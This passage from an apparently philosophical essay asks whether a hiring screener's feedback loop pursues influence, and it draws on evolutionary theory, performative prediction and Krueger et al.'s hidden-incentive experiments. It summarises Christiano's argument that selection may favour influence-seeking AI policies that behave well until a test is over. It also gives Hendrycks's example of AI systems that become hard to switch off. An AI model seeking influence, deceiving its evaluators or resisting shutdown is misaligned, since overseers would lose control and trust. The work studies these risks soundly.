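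Winning votes would also not be the model's only function. Retraining keeps the settings that best predict who will stay, so predicting this is one of the model's functions regardless of how the firms make their renewals. A claim about influence would apply to whatever makes C's picks differ from those of an equally accurate version.

Justin Garson's account is the most useful for the screener because it doesn't require anything to reproduce. It requires only that some members of a population last longer than others because of what they do, as some connections between brain cells do. An obvious objection is that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks their hardness has a function. Garson replies that the rocks don't form a population in the relevant sense, because whether one survives makes no difference to the others. The versions of the screener do affect each other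 if firms choose among them, since a contract that goes to C doesn't go to A.

### Persistence without reproduction

So far, selection has acted on versions of the software. "The loop" usually also includes the vendor, the firms and the managers who vote. There may be only one such loop, and it does not reproduce.

Biologists have had this argument about the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that life and its surroundings together keep the Earth habitable. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) recounts the objection by Richard Dawkins and Stephen Jay Gould that Gaia can't evolve by natural selection, because there is only one Gaia and it doesn't reproduce. Frédéric Bouchard and W. Ford Doolittle answer such objections by loosening the requirement of reproduction. Bouchard argues that differences in how long things persist can be enough for selection. Doolittle and Andrew Inkpen propose, under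 the name "it's the song, not the singer", that selection can favor a pattern that keeps recurring even when different organisms carry it out.

Survival alone explains little. The claim that survivors have properties that let them survive is nearly a tautology. Godfrey-Smith adds that if nothing multiplies, the population can only shrink, so selection can't help explain where a complicated trait came from. Suppose 100 vendors each start a loop and nobody copies any of them. Ten happen to place supporters of the software. If all ten survive while half of the other 90 fail, the proportion that place supporters rises from 10% to about 18%, even though no loop has become better at placing them.

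The song is a better comparison for the screener. The software, contracts and managers can all change while the same routine continues, in which firms hire through the screener, promote the people it picked and let them vote on it. If other firms take up the routine because it seems to work, it can spread and vary as well as persist. Showing this requires evidence that firms copy the routine from one another. The case for versions is easier to make, because a vendor can install another copy of C at a new firm whenever it gets a contract.

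### Niche construction

Beavers build dams that create ponds, and the ponds then affect which traits are useful to a beaver. Biologists call this niche construction. The screener could similarly change the firms that use it, because it helps select the people who will later choose among its versions.

Suppose a firm has ten managers and needs six votes to extend its use of the screener. Among managers hired by people, 30% favor extending it. Among those C picked, 80% do. When C has picked two of the ten, the expected number in favor is $8 \times 0.3 + 2 \times 0.8 = 4$. When it has picked six, the number is $4 \times 0.3 + 6 \times 0.8 = 6$, and the vote will probably be close. C's rule has not changed, but its earlier picks have made the firm more likely to keep using it.

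Niche construction doesn't have to help the thing that does it. Only 20% of the managers A picks favor wider use, so if A had picked six of the ten, the expected number in favor would be 2.4. A's picks would gradually produce a firm where most managers don't favor wider use of the screener.

If C's managers vote for the screener in general, their votes also help its competitors A and B, just as other animals benefit from a beaver's pond. All three versions might then grow by 16%, which brings the covariance back to zero. In that case, the growth claim would be true even though the selection claim would be false. Selection favors C only if its managers help C more than they help A and B.

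Changing one's own conditions of selection doesn't always lead to runaway growth, either. Sober describes a case from R. A. Fisher's work on sex ratios. Suppose a generation of 60 males and 40 females has 120 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the average male has two offspring and the average female has three. Parents who produce daughters therefore end up with more grandchildren. But this advantage shrinks as daughters become more common, and it disappears when the numbers are equal. The population creates this selection pressure itself, and the pressure restores a balance. C's managers would have the opposite effect at first, because each round of hiring makes the next vote easier to win.

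### Selection arguments about AI

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a similar argument about machine learning in *What failure looks like* (2019). He says that some patterns, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth, tend to expand their own influence. Once they appear, they can come to dominate a large system unless competition or a deliberate effort holds them back. Training tries huge numbers of policies and keeps those that score well. If some of them understand the world and seek influence, he argues, they will score well because doing well in training is a good way to get influence.

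Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such policies. He worries that many different goals could lead to seeking influence, while the goal the developers intended is a narrow target. But training changes policies gradually, so it may produce ones that do roughly the right thing before any are sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He also warns that choosing systems that seem well behaved may favor those best at seeming so.

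One commenter cites a well-known example of an AI that steered a boat in a racing game and collected power-ups instead of finishing the race. The commenter asks why, if the AI were seeking influence, it didn't finish the race to win its developers' trust. Christiano replies that he is mostly worried about selection within a system producing influence-seeking behavior, and less about a system working out that influence would help with the goal it was given.

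That reply brings Christiano close to the evolutionary view of the screener. His influence-seekers also come from selection without a planner, but once they exist they can plan. They can recognize a test and behave well until it is over, while the screener's versions only read résumés. His argument therefore supports the idea that selection can favor influence without anyone intending it, but much of the danger he describes comes from what the selected systems can do afterwards.

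Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has since turned this kind of argument into a procedure. An analyst first works out what actions a pattern of thinking inside an AI would choose, then uses a causal graph to find how much those actions would cause the pattern to have influence through deployment. The result is a measure of how strongly selection favors the pattern. This avoids the problem with the Price equation because it counts only what the actions cause, not what merely correlates with them. For the screener, the graph would need one path from shortlists to votes and another from shortlists to satisfied employers, and someone would have to estimate the strength of each.

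Hendrycks applies natural selection to AI systems more broadly. He argues that competition between companies and between armies will favor AIs with selfish traits, even if the AIs have no selfish intentions. In one of his examples, one AI is easy to switch off and another is so built into daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. People are more likely to switch off the first, so the second is more likely to spread. For the same reason, a screener that a firm has connected to its payroll might last longer than a better one that isn't connected.

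*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, uses "selfish" broadly, for traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. Hendrycks counts an AI as behaving selfishly when it automates a task and leaves people without jobs. By that standard, any screener that replaces recruiters is selfish, even if the firms bought it only for its accuracy. Accuracy and a talent for winning votes would both count as selfish traits, so we can't tell from the label which one the firms' renewals favored.

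His example of web browsers also suggests that a more useful product can replace one that is hard to remove. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer an advantage for a while by making it necessary for some websites and preventing users from removing it. People still left it for browsers that were faster and worked better, and Microsoft retired it in 2022.

Hendrycks says that anyone who considers selection negligible has to argue that it will be weak because adaptation is slow, there are few different AIs, or there is little competition. That argument is easy to make for the screener, which has three versions and one round of renewals a year, so even a strong preference for C would take years to change much. Selection could have a much larger effect on a platform that compares many versions of a ranker every week.

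He also rejects the idea that developers can breed AIs for good behavior, as farmers breed calm cattle. He argues that companies under pressure pick what keeps them competitive, so what looks like artificial selection is mostly natural selection carried out by people. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich disagree, and think AI development so far has more in common with domestication. In the screener's case, which view fits depends on how much choice the firms have. A firm that could easily drop C is breeding its software, whether or not it considers what it is breeding for. If its rivals all use C and it can't hire fast enough without it, the firm has much less control over which version spreads.

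## The view that the loop has effects and the goals belong to people

On the deflationary view, the people who build, buy and run the screener have goals, and the loop only has effects. Someone who holds this view can accept that the screener went from 20 to 23.2 of every 100 hires, and even that version C spread because of the managers it picked. They deny that this is any reason to say the loop pursues influence.

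### The process and its products

Biologists often talk about organisms as if they had plans. They might say that a cactus aims to survive and that its spines are a strategy against animals that would eat it. The philosopher Samir Okasha calls this "agential thinking" and examines it in his book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). Wilson explains in a review of the same title that Okasha distinguishes between treating the products of selection, such as the cactus, as agents and treating the process of selection as an agent. Okasha thinks that biologists can often justify talking this way about organisms, but that doing so about selection itself tends to cause confusion.

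Unlike "Version C is trying to win votes," which is about a product of selection, "The loop optimizes for the screener's influence" is about the process, and Okasha distrusts claims of that kind.

One reason for his distrust is that selection doesn't always maximize anything. Okasha finds that several well-known models in which natural selection maximizes fitness depend on assumptions that don't always hold. The screener could be a similar case. Suppose the vendor adds a version D, and the managers it picks campaign against the other versions. D goes from 5 hires to 8, while the others together fall from 15 to 10. D now makes about 44% of the screener's decisions, up from 25%, but the screener's total has dropped from 20 hires to 18. If we had treated the process as an agent pursuing the screener's influence, we would have predicted that the total would rise.

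Claims about a single version avoid this problem but face another. Okasha holds that we should treat an organism as an agent only if it has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal. Version C may not meet this condition, because retraining shapes C to predict who will stay, while the firms may keep C because their managers like the software. If an update makes C more accurate but less popular with managers, it's hard to say whether the update served C's purpose. Wilson thinks the condition can't require complete unity, since we count people as agents even though their aims conflict.

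Wilson also discusses a case that resembles the managers' votes. Some red fire ant workers carry a gene variant and kill queens that lack it, probably recognizing them by smell. Wilson asks why we can't just describe the ants as the agents, since they do the killing, instead of saying that the gene has the goal of eliminating its competitor. He thinks we should attribute goals to genes only when we have to. Similarly, the managers do the voting, and we may not need to assume any purpose beyond their liking for the software.

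Okasha's distinction is a good reason not to assume that a loop pursues influence just because it involves selection. But it leaves open whether a particular loop raises the screener's influence by favoring certain versions. Okasha says that biologists have to justify claims about adaptation with evidence rather than theory. The selection claim also does not require the process to be an agent. D's history could support that claim for D while refuting it for the screener as a whole.

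### Few versions and deliberate edits

A process can meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, retention and differential fitness while having little in common with the evolution of eyes or wings. Godfrey-Smith therefore treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree and distinguishes paradigm cases of natural selection from marginal ones. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) use his framework to argue that AI development is far from a paradigm case. The screener also scores low on most of their criteria.

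| | Paradigm case | The screener |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Plentiful, from mutation and sex | Three versions |
| Copying | Very accurate, with occasional errors | Exact |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | The vendor can replace the whole model |
| Inheritance | From parents | The vendor can copy a feature of B into A and C |
| Reproduction | Distinct from growth | A version mostly gets more or fewer jobs |
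| Reasons for success | The organism's own features | Partly which firms happened to buy it |

Copying matters because it can produce new variants. When a plant or animal cell copies its DNA and divides, it usually introduces no more than about one mutation per ten billion base pairs, but even that gives selection new variants to act on. When the vendor installs C at another firm, however, the copy is identical, so new versions can come only from retraining or an employee's edit. Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as marginal cases because they also spread without varying.

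They think the most important difference is that people direct the process. They compare AI systems to domesticated animals, whose reproduction humans control. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. This meets all of Lewontin's conditions but produces the opposite of selfishness. Other breeders have selected dogs for viciousness, so domesticated animals aren't necessarily safe, and their traits depend on what the breeders want.

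Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI development fits Lewontin's definition, which includes breeding, and then predicts the selfishness that is typical of selection without a breeder. Hendrycks had said that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the definition applies to both, but they think the traits we should expect depend on which kind of selection it is.

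They also use dogs to make fun of attributing goals where a breeder's wishes are enough to explain a trait. People breed cocker spaniels with floppy ears because they find the ears cute. It adds nothing to say that the spaniels' genes cleverly manipulate people into copying them by producing those ears. Likewise, if firms keep C because it is accurate, there's no need to say that C uses its accuracy to get itself renewed.

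Competition between firms doesn't necessarily change this. Boudry and Friederich point out that airlines have competed for decades while flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. But passengers hear about crashes, while firms comparing versions of the screener see its price and how long new hires stay, and may never see that managers hired through one version vote differently from those hired through another.

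Breeders can also get traits they never wanted. Boudry and Friederich mention that attempts to breed new potatoes often produced poisonous ones. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who study evolution and AI, argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding AI can go wrong too, because people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behavior, which is a poor way to find rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that until recently all breeders had to judge by outward traits, and that farmers bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

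That answer works for traits that a breeder can see and reject, but less well for traits that affect the breeder. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes an objection by Müller and colleagues that breeders selected animals for traits like fur color, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control, whereas the traits people want in AI may make it harder to control. Boudry replies that chess computers have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. But the screener, unlike a chess computer, picks the people who decide whether to keep it.

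The comparison with breeding is therefore a much stronger objection to the idea that the screener will develop elaborate ways to gain influence than to the selection claim. Three versions and one round of renewals a year are far too few for such elaborate ways to develop. But as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, Lewontin's conditions don't specify where variation comes from or who does the selecting, so a version can persist because of its effect on votes even if the vendor wrote it on purpose and the firms chose it.

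### Fodor and the polar bear

Fodor's objection, that a mindless process can't favor one of two traits that always occur together, would apply even to a textbook case of natural selection. Polar bears are white and match the snow. In the Arctic, any bear with one of these traits has the other, so we can ask which one selection favored. If somebody had bred the bears, we could ask what the breeder had in mind, but natural selection has no intentions we could ask about.

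Fodor argues that selection could respond only to what actually happened to the bears. There was no green snow, so he doesn't think we can show that matching the snow is what counts by pointing out that white bears would do badly if snow were green. He allows that scientific laws about which traits lead to success might settle the question, but he doubts that such laws exist, since what helps an animal depends so heavily on its surroundings.

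Suppose that everywhere version C has been used, managers have liked it, it has won renewals and it has come to decide more hires. If Fodor is right, there may be no fact about whether C's rule persists because it pleases managers, wins renewals or gains influence, and we could choose whichever description we liked.

The best reply is Sober's point that the traits can have different effects, so selection doesn't need to distinguish them. Someone could compare those effects by dyeing a few bears brown or moving some white ones to a forest. The earlier experiment with equally accurate versions makes the same kind of comparison for the screener, and could show that managers' views matter independently of accuracy.

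Influence requires a different experiment because it is a later effect of the managers' views, not a rival to them. Their views lead to votes, votes lead to contracts, and contracts lead to more hires decided. C could win contracts because its managers like it, even if the number of hires it decides makes no difference to whether it survives. In that case, C's influence would result from its success without contributing to it.

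We can test this by limiting how many hires C decides. At the firms described earlier, ten managers vote and six must be in favor. Among managers picked by C, 80% favor the software, compared with 30% of the others. At half the firms, chosen at random, C has picked six of the ten managers. At the other half, a cap on its use has limited it to two. If the managers vote independently, the vote should go in C's favor at about 65% of the firms in the first group and about 14% of the capped firms.

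If that happens, deciding many hires this year helps C get renewed next year, so its influence is part of the reason it persists. If the two groups renew equally often, C wins its contracts some other way. Either result gives "for influence" a definite meaning without attributing intentions to a mindless process.

Fodor still has a point about traits that can never occur separately. If only people and the screener decide hires, the screener deciding 23.2 of every 100 is the same fact as people deciding only 76.8. A person who planned this could want to promote the software without caring about reducing the role of people, or the reverse. No experiment could show that the loop favors one over the other. But this only means that the loop has nothing as specific as a human desire. It can still be true that C persists partly because it decides many hires.

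### Whether the operators' goals explain the growth

The vendor wants sales, and the firms want to hire cheaply. If these goals explain why the screener is spreading, there is no need to suppose a further goal of influence, just as there is no need to suppose that the spaniel's genes scheme.

Müller and colleagues warned that even if AI companies select for docile systems, platforms may later select for engagement and so bring back "selfish" traits. Boudry agrees that this could cause harm, but compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. The companies wanted profit, so nobody needs to attribute a goal to the cigarette. It also doesn't matter to him that there are many selectors with different aims. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops without a central plan, and he still counts this as breeding.

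This explanation can be tested, because a goal like cheap hiring also predicts when use of the screener should fall. If a recruiter costs $400 per hire and the screener costs $300, a firm that wants cheap hiring should use the screener more. If the vendor then raises the price to $500 and nothing else changes, the firm should use it less. If the screener's share keeps rising anyway, cheap hiring doesn't explain the growth, though habit or the trouble of switching still might.

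Growth that harms the people *subject* to a system is poor evidence against the operators' explanation. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook discusses a video recommender trained to maximize watch time. He calls such a system adversarial toward its users if it behaves as if it were maximizing something that depends on their acting against their considered goals, as when someone who wanted to sleep keeps watching. The recommender can be adversarial in this sense without representing those goals. But the platform wants people to watch, so the platform's goal explains the extra viewing. Similarly, rejected applicants may hate the screener, but they don't decide whether to buy it.

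Growth that every operator regrets doesn't show that the loop has goals either. Each firm might use the screener because its rivals would otherwise hire faster, even though every firm would prefer to go back to human recruiters. Boudry and Friederich accept that competition can have results nobody intended. But each firm's wish to keep up with its rivals explains why it bought the software.

A more convincing case would need operators who wanted to reduce the screener's influence, said so beforehand, and used means that should have worked. Suppose the firms' directors assign the screener to firms at random, and the vendor offers every firm the same price and makes the same sales effort. The directors later decide that the screener should determine no more than 15 of every 100 hires, so they hire extra recruiters and tell managers to use them. A year later, the share has fallen to 15 percent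 at firms where people had picked most of the managers, but it has risen at firms where the screener had picked most of them, because those managers keep sending it their openings.

The directors' goals can't explain this result, and neither can the vendor's, since the vendor treated all the firms alike. A defender of the deflationary view could still explain it by the goals of other people, namely the managers, who find the software quick and pleasant to use.

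This is true, but it doesn't explain why such managers are common at some firms and rare at others. If a choir admits only sopranos, each singer's voice explains why she sings high notes, but the auditions explain why there are no basses. Similarly, each manager's opinion explains that manager's behavior, while the screener's earlier picks explain why 80% of the managers it chose share the opinion and only 30% of the others do. The operators' explanation takes people's goals as given, but here the loop has helped determine whose goals have influence.

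Boudry's own comparison allows for this, because he says many of the decisions that shaped medieval crops and dog breeds were unconscious. If breeders don't know they are favoring a trait, their goals can explain why they kept certain animals but not why the breed ended up with that trait. The firms might likewise keep C for its low price and end up with more managers who vote for it.

People with ordinary goals still make every decision in the loop, and none of this makes it a separate agent with its own wishes. But an explanation based only on the operators' goals would have predicted a share of 15 at every firm. Most real growth will be harder to interpret, because operators usually want their products to spread or don't care, and in both cases their goals and the loop's effects lead to the same prediction.

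### Goals as self-maintenance

Some theorists think the loop has no goals of its own because nothing is at stake for it. On their view, a system has its own goals only if it has to keep working to stay in existence. A bacterium dies if it stops repairing its membrane and taking in food. Food can therefore be good *for the bacterium*, whereas a thermostat has no such stake in the temperature of the room.

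López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) develop a version of this idea in *A Matter of Time*. They note that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behavior, so stability alone doesn't make something an agent. A user or designer gives a thermostat its purpose. In an organism, each part has a purpose because it helps maintain the whole, which keeps the part working. The things that hold the organism together decay, so the organism has to keep rebuilding them.

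The screener's loop fits part of this description. Its contracts expire each year, and its own past picks help to renew them. This support decays unless the screener keeps placing managers who vote for it. Suppose C has picked six of a firm's ten managers and then stops placing new ones. If two of the six leave each year and people hire their replacements, C's chance of winning the vote falls from about 65% to 35% after one year, 14% after two and 5% after three.

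Boudry's view of interests gives the loop some further support, even though he is skeptical of AI goals. He says that genes have "interests", despite having no minds, because their effects determine how common they will be in later generations. He denies that a deployed language model has any such stake, since its future doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. But C's future use does depend on whom it picks. If this kind of feedback is enough for a gene to have interests, it's hard to see why C couldn't have them in the same thin sense. Boudry could reply that C lacks genes' long history of selection, or that it isn't cohesive enough to have a future at stake.

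By the standard that López-Díaz and Gershenson use, though, the loop falls well short. It renews the managers' support, but it doesn't make the servers, write the software, pay the managers or set the rule that six votes are enough. Other people do all of this for their own reasons. The loop is more like a candle flame than the bacterium. A flame helps to maintain itself by melting the wax that feeds it, but it doesn't make the wax or the wick. Crook judges recommenders similarly. He thinks they pursue their objectives well enough to stay deployed, but he rates them very low on embodiment, partly because they don't maintain the physical conditions for their own existence.

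This may be a good reason to deny that the loop has interests that could be harmed. It is a weaker reason to deny that the loop optimizes, because a chess program searches for winning moves without maintaining itself. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat the source of a system's purposes as one consideration among several, and they don't claim that it separates every organism from every possible machine. Still, C is very different from a living thing. If every firm cancels its contract, C goes out of use, but the vendor can keep the file for ten years, then reinstall it, and it will work exactly as before.

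## Does any part of the loop respond to its own influence?

The views first disagree about whether some part of the loop must respond to the loop's own effects. If reliably reaching an outcome is enough, no part needs to respond. The causal definition of an agent requires this response, so it excludes the rock that happens to fit a pipe. The evolutionary view requires that the firms' past choices depended on what each version did. Predicting the screener's behavior from a goal of influence assumes that some part of the loop will respond when the route to influence changes.

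In the screener's loop, the vendor's yearly retraining and the firms' choice among versions could each respond to the loop's own influence. Research on performative prediction offers a precise way to examine both. It distinguishes between lowering a model's error by fitting the data better and lowering it by changing the data so that they become easier to fit.

### Learning and steering

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative forecast of the economy would change what people did and so make itself wrong. According to the review *Performative Prediction*, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered in 1954 that if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, at least one forecast will come true after it is published. Suppose 46% of people would vote for a party if a poll gave it 40%, and 56% would if the poll gave it 60%.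 If the response changes evenly in between, a poll giving it 52% will be exactly right.

Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues brought this idea into machine learning in 2020 with a paper also called *Performative Prediction*. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's settings, $\ell(z;\theta)$ for its loss on a data point $z$, and $p_\theta(z)$ for how probable that data point is once the model is in use. The model's average loss on the data it brings about is its performative risk:

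$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \int \ell(z;\theta)\, p_\theta(z)\, dz$$

The settings appear twice, once in the loss and once in the data. By the product rule, the gradient therefore has two terms:

$$\nabla \mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \underbrace{\int \nabla \ell(z;\theta)\, p_\theta(z)\, dz}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\int \ell(z;\theta)\, \nabla p_\theta(z)\, dz}_{\text{steering}}$$

The learning term is how much the loss would change if the data stayed the same, and the steering term is how much it would change because the data move.

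In *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) derive the gradient in this form and point out that the learning term is easier to estimate than the steering term. A vendor can estimate the learning term by averaging over its present records. The steering term depends on what people would have done under a different model, which those records can't show by themselves because they all come from the one model that was in use.

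Plain retraining avoids the difficulty by ignoring the second term. It takes the data that the current model $\theta_k$ produced, treats them as fixed, and finds the settings that fit them best:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\theta} \int \ell(z;\theta)\, p_{\theta_k}(z)\, dz$$

Nothing in this formula registers that the new model will change the data again.

### Where retraining settles

Suppose a very simple screener makes the same prediction $\theta$, between 0 and 1, for everyone it passes. It predicts how much longer than average they will stay, in some unit. The true average is 0 whatever it predicts. But when the prediction is higher, the firms treat their new hires more alike, so lengths of stay vary less, with a variance of $1 - 0.5\theta$. If the loss is squared error, the performative risk is

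$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \theta^2 + 1 - 0.5\theta$$

The first part is the penalty for predicting something other than the true average, and the rest is the variance that no prediction could remove.

| Prediction | Penalty for missing the average | Variance of outcomes | Realized loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.875 | 0.9375 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
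| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The learning term is $2\theta$ and the steering term is $-0.5$. They cancel at $\theta = 0.25$, which has the lowest realized loss, 0.9375. Retraining ends up at $\theta = 0$ instead, with a loss of 1, because 0 is the best prediction on any fixed set of these data.

If the vendor retrains in small steps, the screener's prediction passes the best value, 0.25, and continues toward 0. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies the prediction by 0.8, so it goes from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.32, 0.256 and 0.205. The realized loss falls to about 0.9375 and then climbs back toward 1, even though every update reduces the loss on the records the vendor has at the time. On the records collected at 0.25, for example, switching to 0 would cut the loss to 0.875. But the switch raises the variance again, so the realized loss is 1.

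The prediction of 0 is *performatively stable*, meaning that no other model does better on the data that results from predicting 0. The prediction of 0.25 is the *performative optimum*, meaning that it does at least as well on the data it produces as any other model would on its own data. The review *Performative Prediction* compares stable models to echo chambers, since the data they generate never contradict them. A vendor could check for stability with one year of records, but to check that 0.25 is the optimum, it would need to know what would happen under models it hasn't tried.

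How much this matters depends on how strongly the data react. The 2020 paper *Performative Prediction* proves that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss is sharply curved and the data respond smoothly. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that, in general, a stable model can be far from optimal. Retraining may also never settle. In an example from Izzo and colleagues, each of two extreme models produces data that favor the other, so full retraining switches between them forever. Retraining in small steps can settle there, but at twice the optimal value.

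### Responding to effects without seeking them

In the screener example, retraining does not respond at all to its own effects, so by the causal test the retraining loop is like the rock. If the firms reacted more strongly, so that the variance fell to $1 - 0.8\theta$, the optimum would move to 0.4, but retraining would still end at 0.

A second example, from the 2020 paper *Performative Prediction*, shows that this isn't always so. A model predicts the toss of a biased coin, and the coin becomes more biased in whatever direction the model predicts. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time without the model's influence, and a prediction above 50% raises that rate by a fifth of the gap between the prediction and 50%. A first model trained on uninfluenced coins predicts 70%. The coin then lands heads 74% of the time, the retrained model predicts 74%, and after a few more rounds both settle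 at 75%. If the coin reacted half as strongly, they would settle at about 72%.

Retraining responds to the effects of its predictions here, because those effects change the average it fits, but it still doesn't steer them. The performative optimum is to predict an 83% chance of heads. The coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time, so the prediction is wrong, but a more lopsided coin is easier to predict, and that gain outweighs the error. Retraining doesn't settle on 83%, because 77% is a better prediction on the resulting data.

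This complicates the causal test, because a loop can respond to changed effects just by following its records. To show steering, one has to find the loop selecting a worse fit to the present data because doing so leads to better data later.

The world also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. In a recession, for example, people may stay longer in their jobs, and the screener's predictions would then rise with no feedback from its own decisions. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the theory to data that change both on their own and in response to the model, and works out when repeated retraining keeps up with these changes.

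Engineers can deliberately add the missing steering term. The algorithm of Izzo and colleagues starts with ordinary retraining, records how the data change as the settings change, and uses the differences to estimate the term. In the screener example, the variance was 0.8 at a prediction of 0.4 and 0.84 at 0.32. Dividing the change in variance by the change in prediction gives $-0.5$, the term that retraining leaves out. The algorithm has to assume a general form for the data, such as a bell curve whose center moves with the model.

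A screener trained this way would contain a part that responds to its own influence over the data. The screener would arguably still lack agency, since it would represent how its predictions change the data but would not aim to gain influence. But somebody would have to build that part. Retraining is simpler, and *SPRINT* (2025), a paper on faster retraining methods, lists as an advantage that retraining in small steps doesn't require knowing how the model shifts the data. So a vendor's ordinary updates are unlikely to produce steering.

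### How an outer loop finds the optimum

An outer loop doesn't need any information about the steering term either. Suppose five groups of firms each use one of the five predictions in the table until the variance has adjusted, and the vendor then compares their losses. The group using 0.25 has the lowest loss, so the vendor gives that version to everyone. The vendor doesn't have to understand why it did well, and may even be puzzled, because on each group's own records 0 would have looked better.

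The review *Performative Prediction* covers several methods that formalize such a search. Some try small changes to the deployed model and follow whichever lowers the realized loss. These can get stuck at a model that is better than similar models but far from the best. Others explore more widely, using methods developed for choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. Each trial gives more information than a gambler would get, because it shows all the data that a model produced as well as its score. The vendor can use those data to rule out some versions without deploying them, so the amount of exploring depends mainly on how complicated people's reactions are.

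These methods are designed to search for the optimum. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested whether the same search would happen without anyone intending it.

### Incentives present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues use three terms for the stages at which an incentive might matter. An incentive is *present* if some behavior would improve performance. A learning method *reveals* it if the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it does behave that way. In the screener example, an incentive to predict 0.25 is present. Retraining hides it and comparing realized losses reveals it, but the firms can't pursue it unless one of the versions on offer predicts something close to 0.25.

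The first test is the prediction task in which a guess can increase the error in one round but reduce it in the next. A learner repeatedly guesses two numbers that both average 0, so guessing 0 for both minimizes the expected squared error in any one round. But if its guess for one of them is above 0.5, the other will be exactly 0 in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error, which is worthwhile if the variance it removes is larger than that.

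The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The learner's objective is to maximize only the current reward, so it should defect every time. If it cooperates, something in the training is responding to the effect of its choices on later rewards, which the learner was supposed to ignore.

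Under ordinary training, learners almost never exploited the incentive in either test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that copies the best learners over the worst. With large populations, learners often failed both tests. Failures were more common in larger populations, which are more likely to include an unusual learner that does well by cooperating. They were also more common with fewer training steps between rounds of copying, which gives the outer loop more chances to copy such a learner.

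Learners cooperated even when the interval between copies was one step. This is surprising, because one would expect an outer loop to favor far-sighted behavior by judging learners over a longer period. Krueger and colleagues illustrate how this might happen with five learners that all cooperate and score 0. One switches to defecting and scores 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. In the next round the new copy scores 1/2, but the original scores −1/2, the lowest of the five. The outer loop then replaces the original with the copy, which is also a defector, and the other three learners go on cooperating.

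They suspect that two separate mechanisms are at work, and they tested each. The obvious one is the longer period over which the outer loop counts rewards. In support of this, when the outer loop added up rewards over the whole interval, learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. The other is a correlation between a learner's past and present choices. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperators tend to be in a better position when the outer loop compares them, even if it looks only at one round.

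To isolate the correlation, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which here keeps a running average of the reward from each action. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But this learner mostly repeats its previous move, so its average for cooperating comes mainly from rounds that followed cooperation, and its average for defecting mainly from rounds that followed defection. The two averages can end up almost equal, and in 3 of 5 runs the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

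That result is fragile. The appendix reports that cooperation took hold in 10 of 30 runs overall, and that the learner always learned to defect unless the researchers gave it a made-up memory of a bad result from defecting and started it as if it had just cooperated. So a learner can come to exploit its own effects without any outer loop, but the experiment gives little reason to expect this to happen often. The evidence for the outer loop is much stronger, because its effect appeared in two different tasks and varied with population size and interval as the researchers had predicted.

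### The recommender simulation

The two tests are deliberately tiny, so Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Seeing an article at the top makes that type of user more interested in that type of article. It also makes them more or less likely to come back, depending on how much the article interested them.

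The experiment consisted of 20 trials with 20 recommenders in each, with and without population-based training. In population-based training, an outer loop copied the recommenders that had predicted clicks most accurately every ten steps. This made the recommenders more accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left.

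A recommender might change its users more just because it is more accurate, so the researchers also compared equally accurate recommenders. Those trained with the outer loop caused less change than the others when accuracy was below about 60%, and more when it was above that. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can detect the incentive. If that holds elsewhere, a weak product could pass a test for steering users and then fail it after becoming more accurate.

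The simulation can't show that real recommenders change their users, because those changes are built into it. It tests whether the outer loop makes them larger. The outer loop did so only when the types of user were about equally common at the start and the mix of users changed faster than their interests did. In the main runs, the rate for the mix was ten times the rate for interests.

### Context swapping

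Krueger and colleagues also tried to hide the incentive again through context swapping, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that each one leaves before it can benefit from its past behavior. If a cooperator moves on after every round, its cooperation raises the score of the rival that arrives next, so the outer loop should not favor cooperating.

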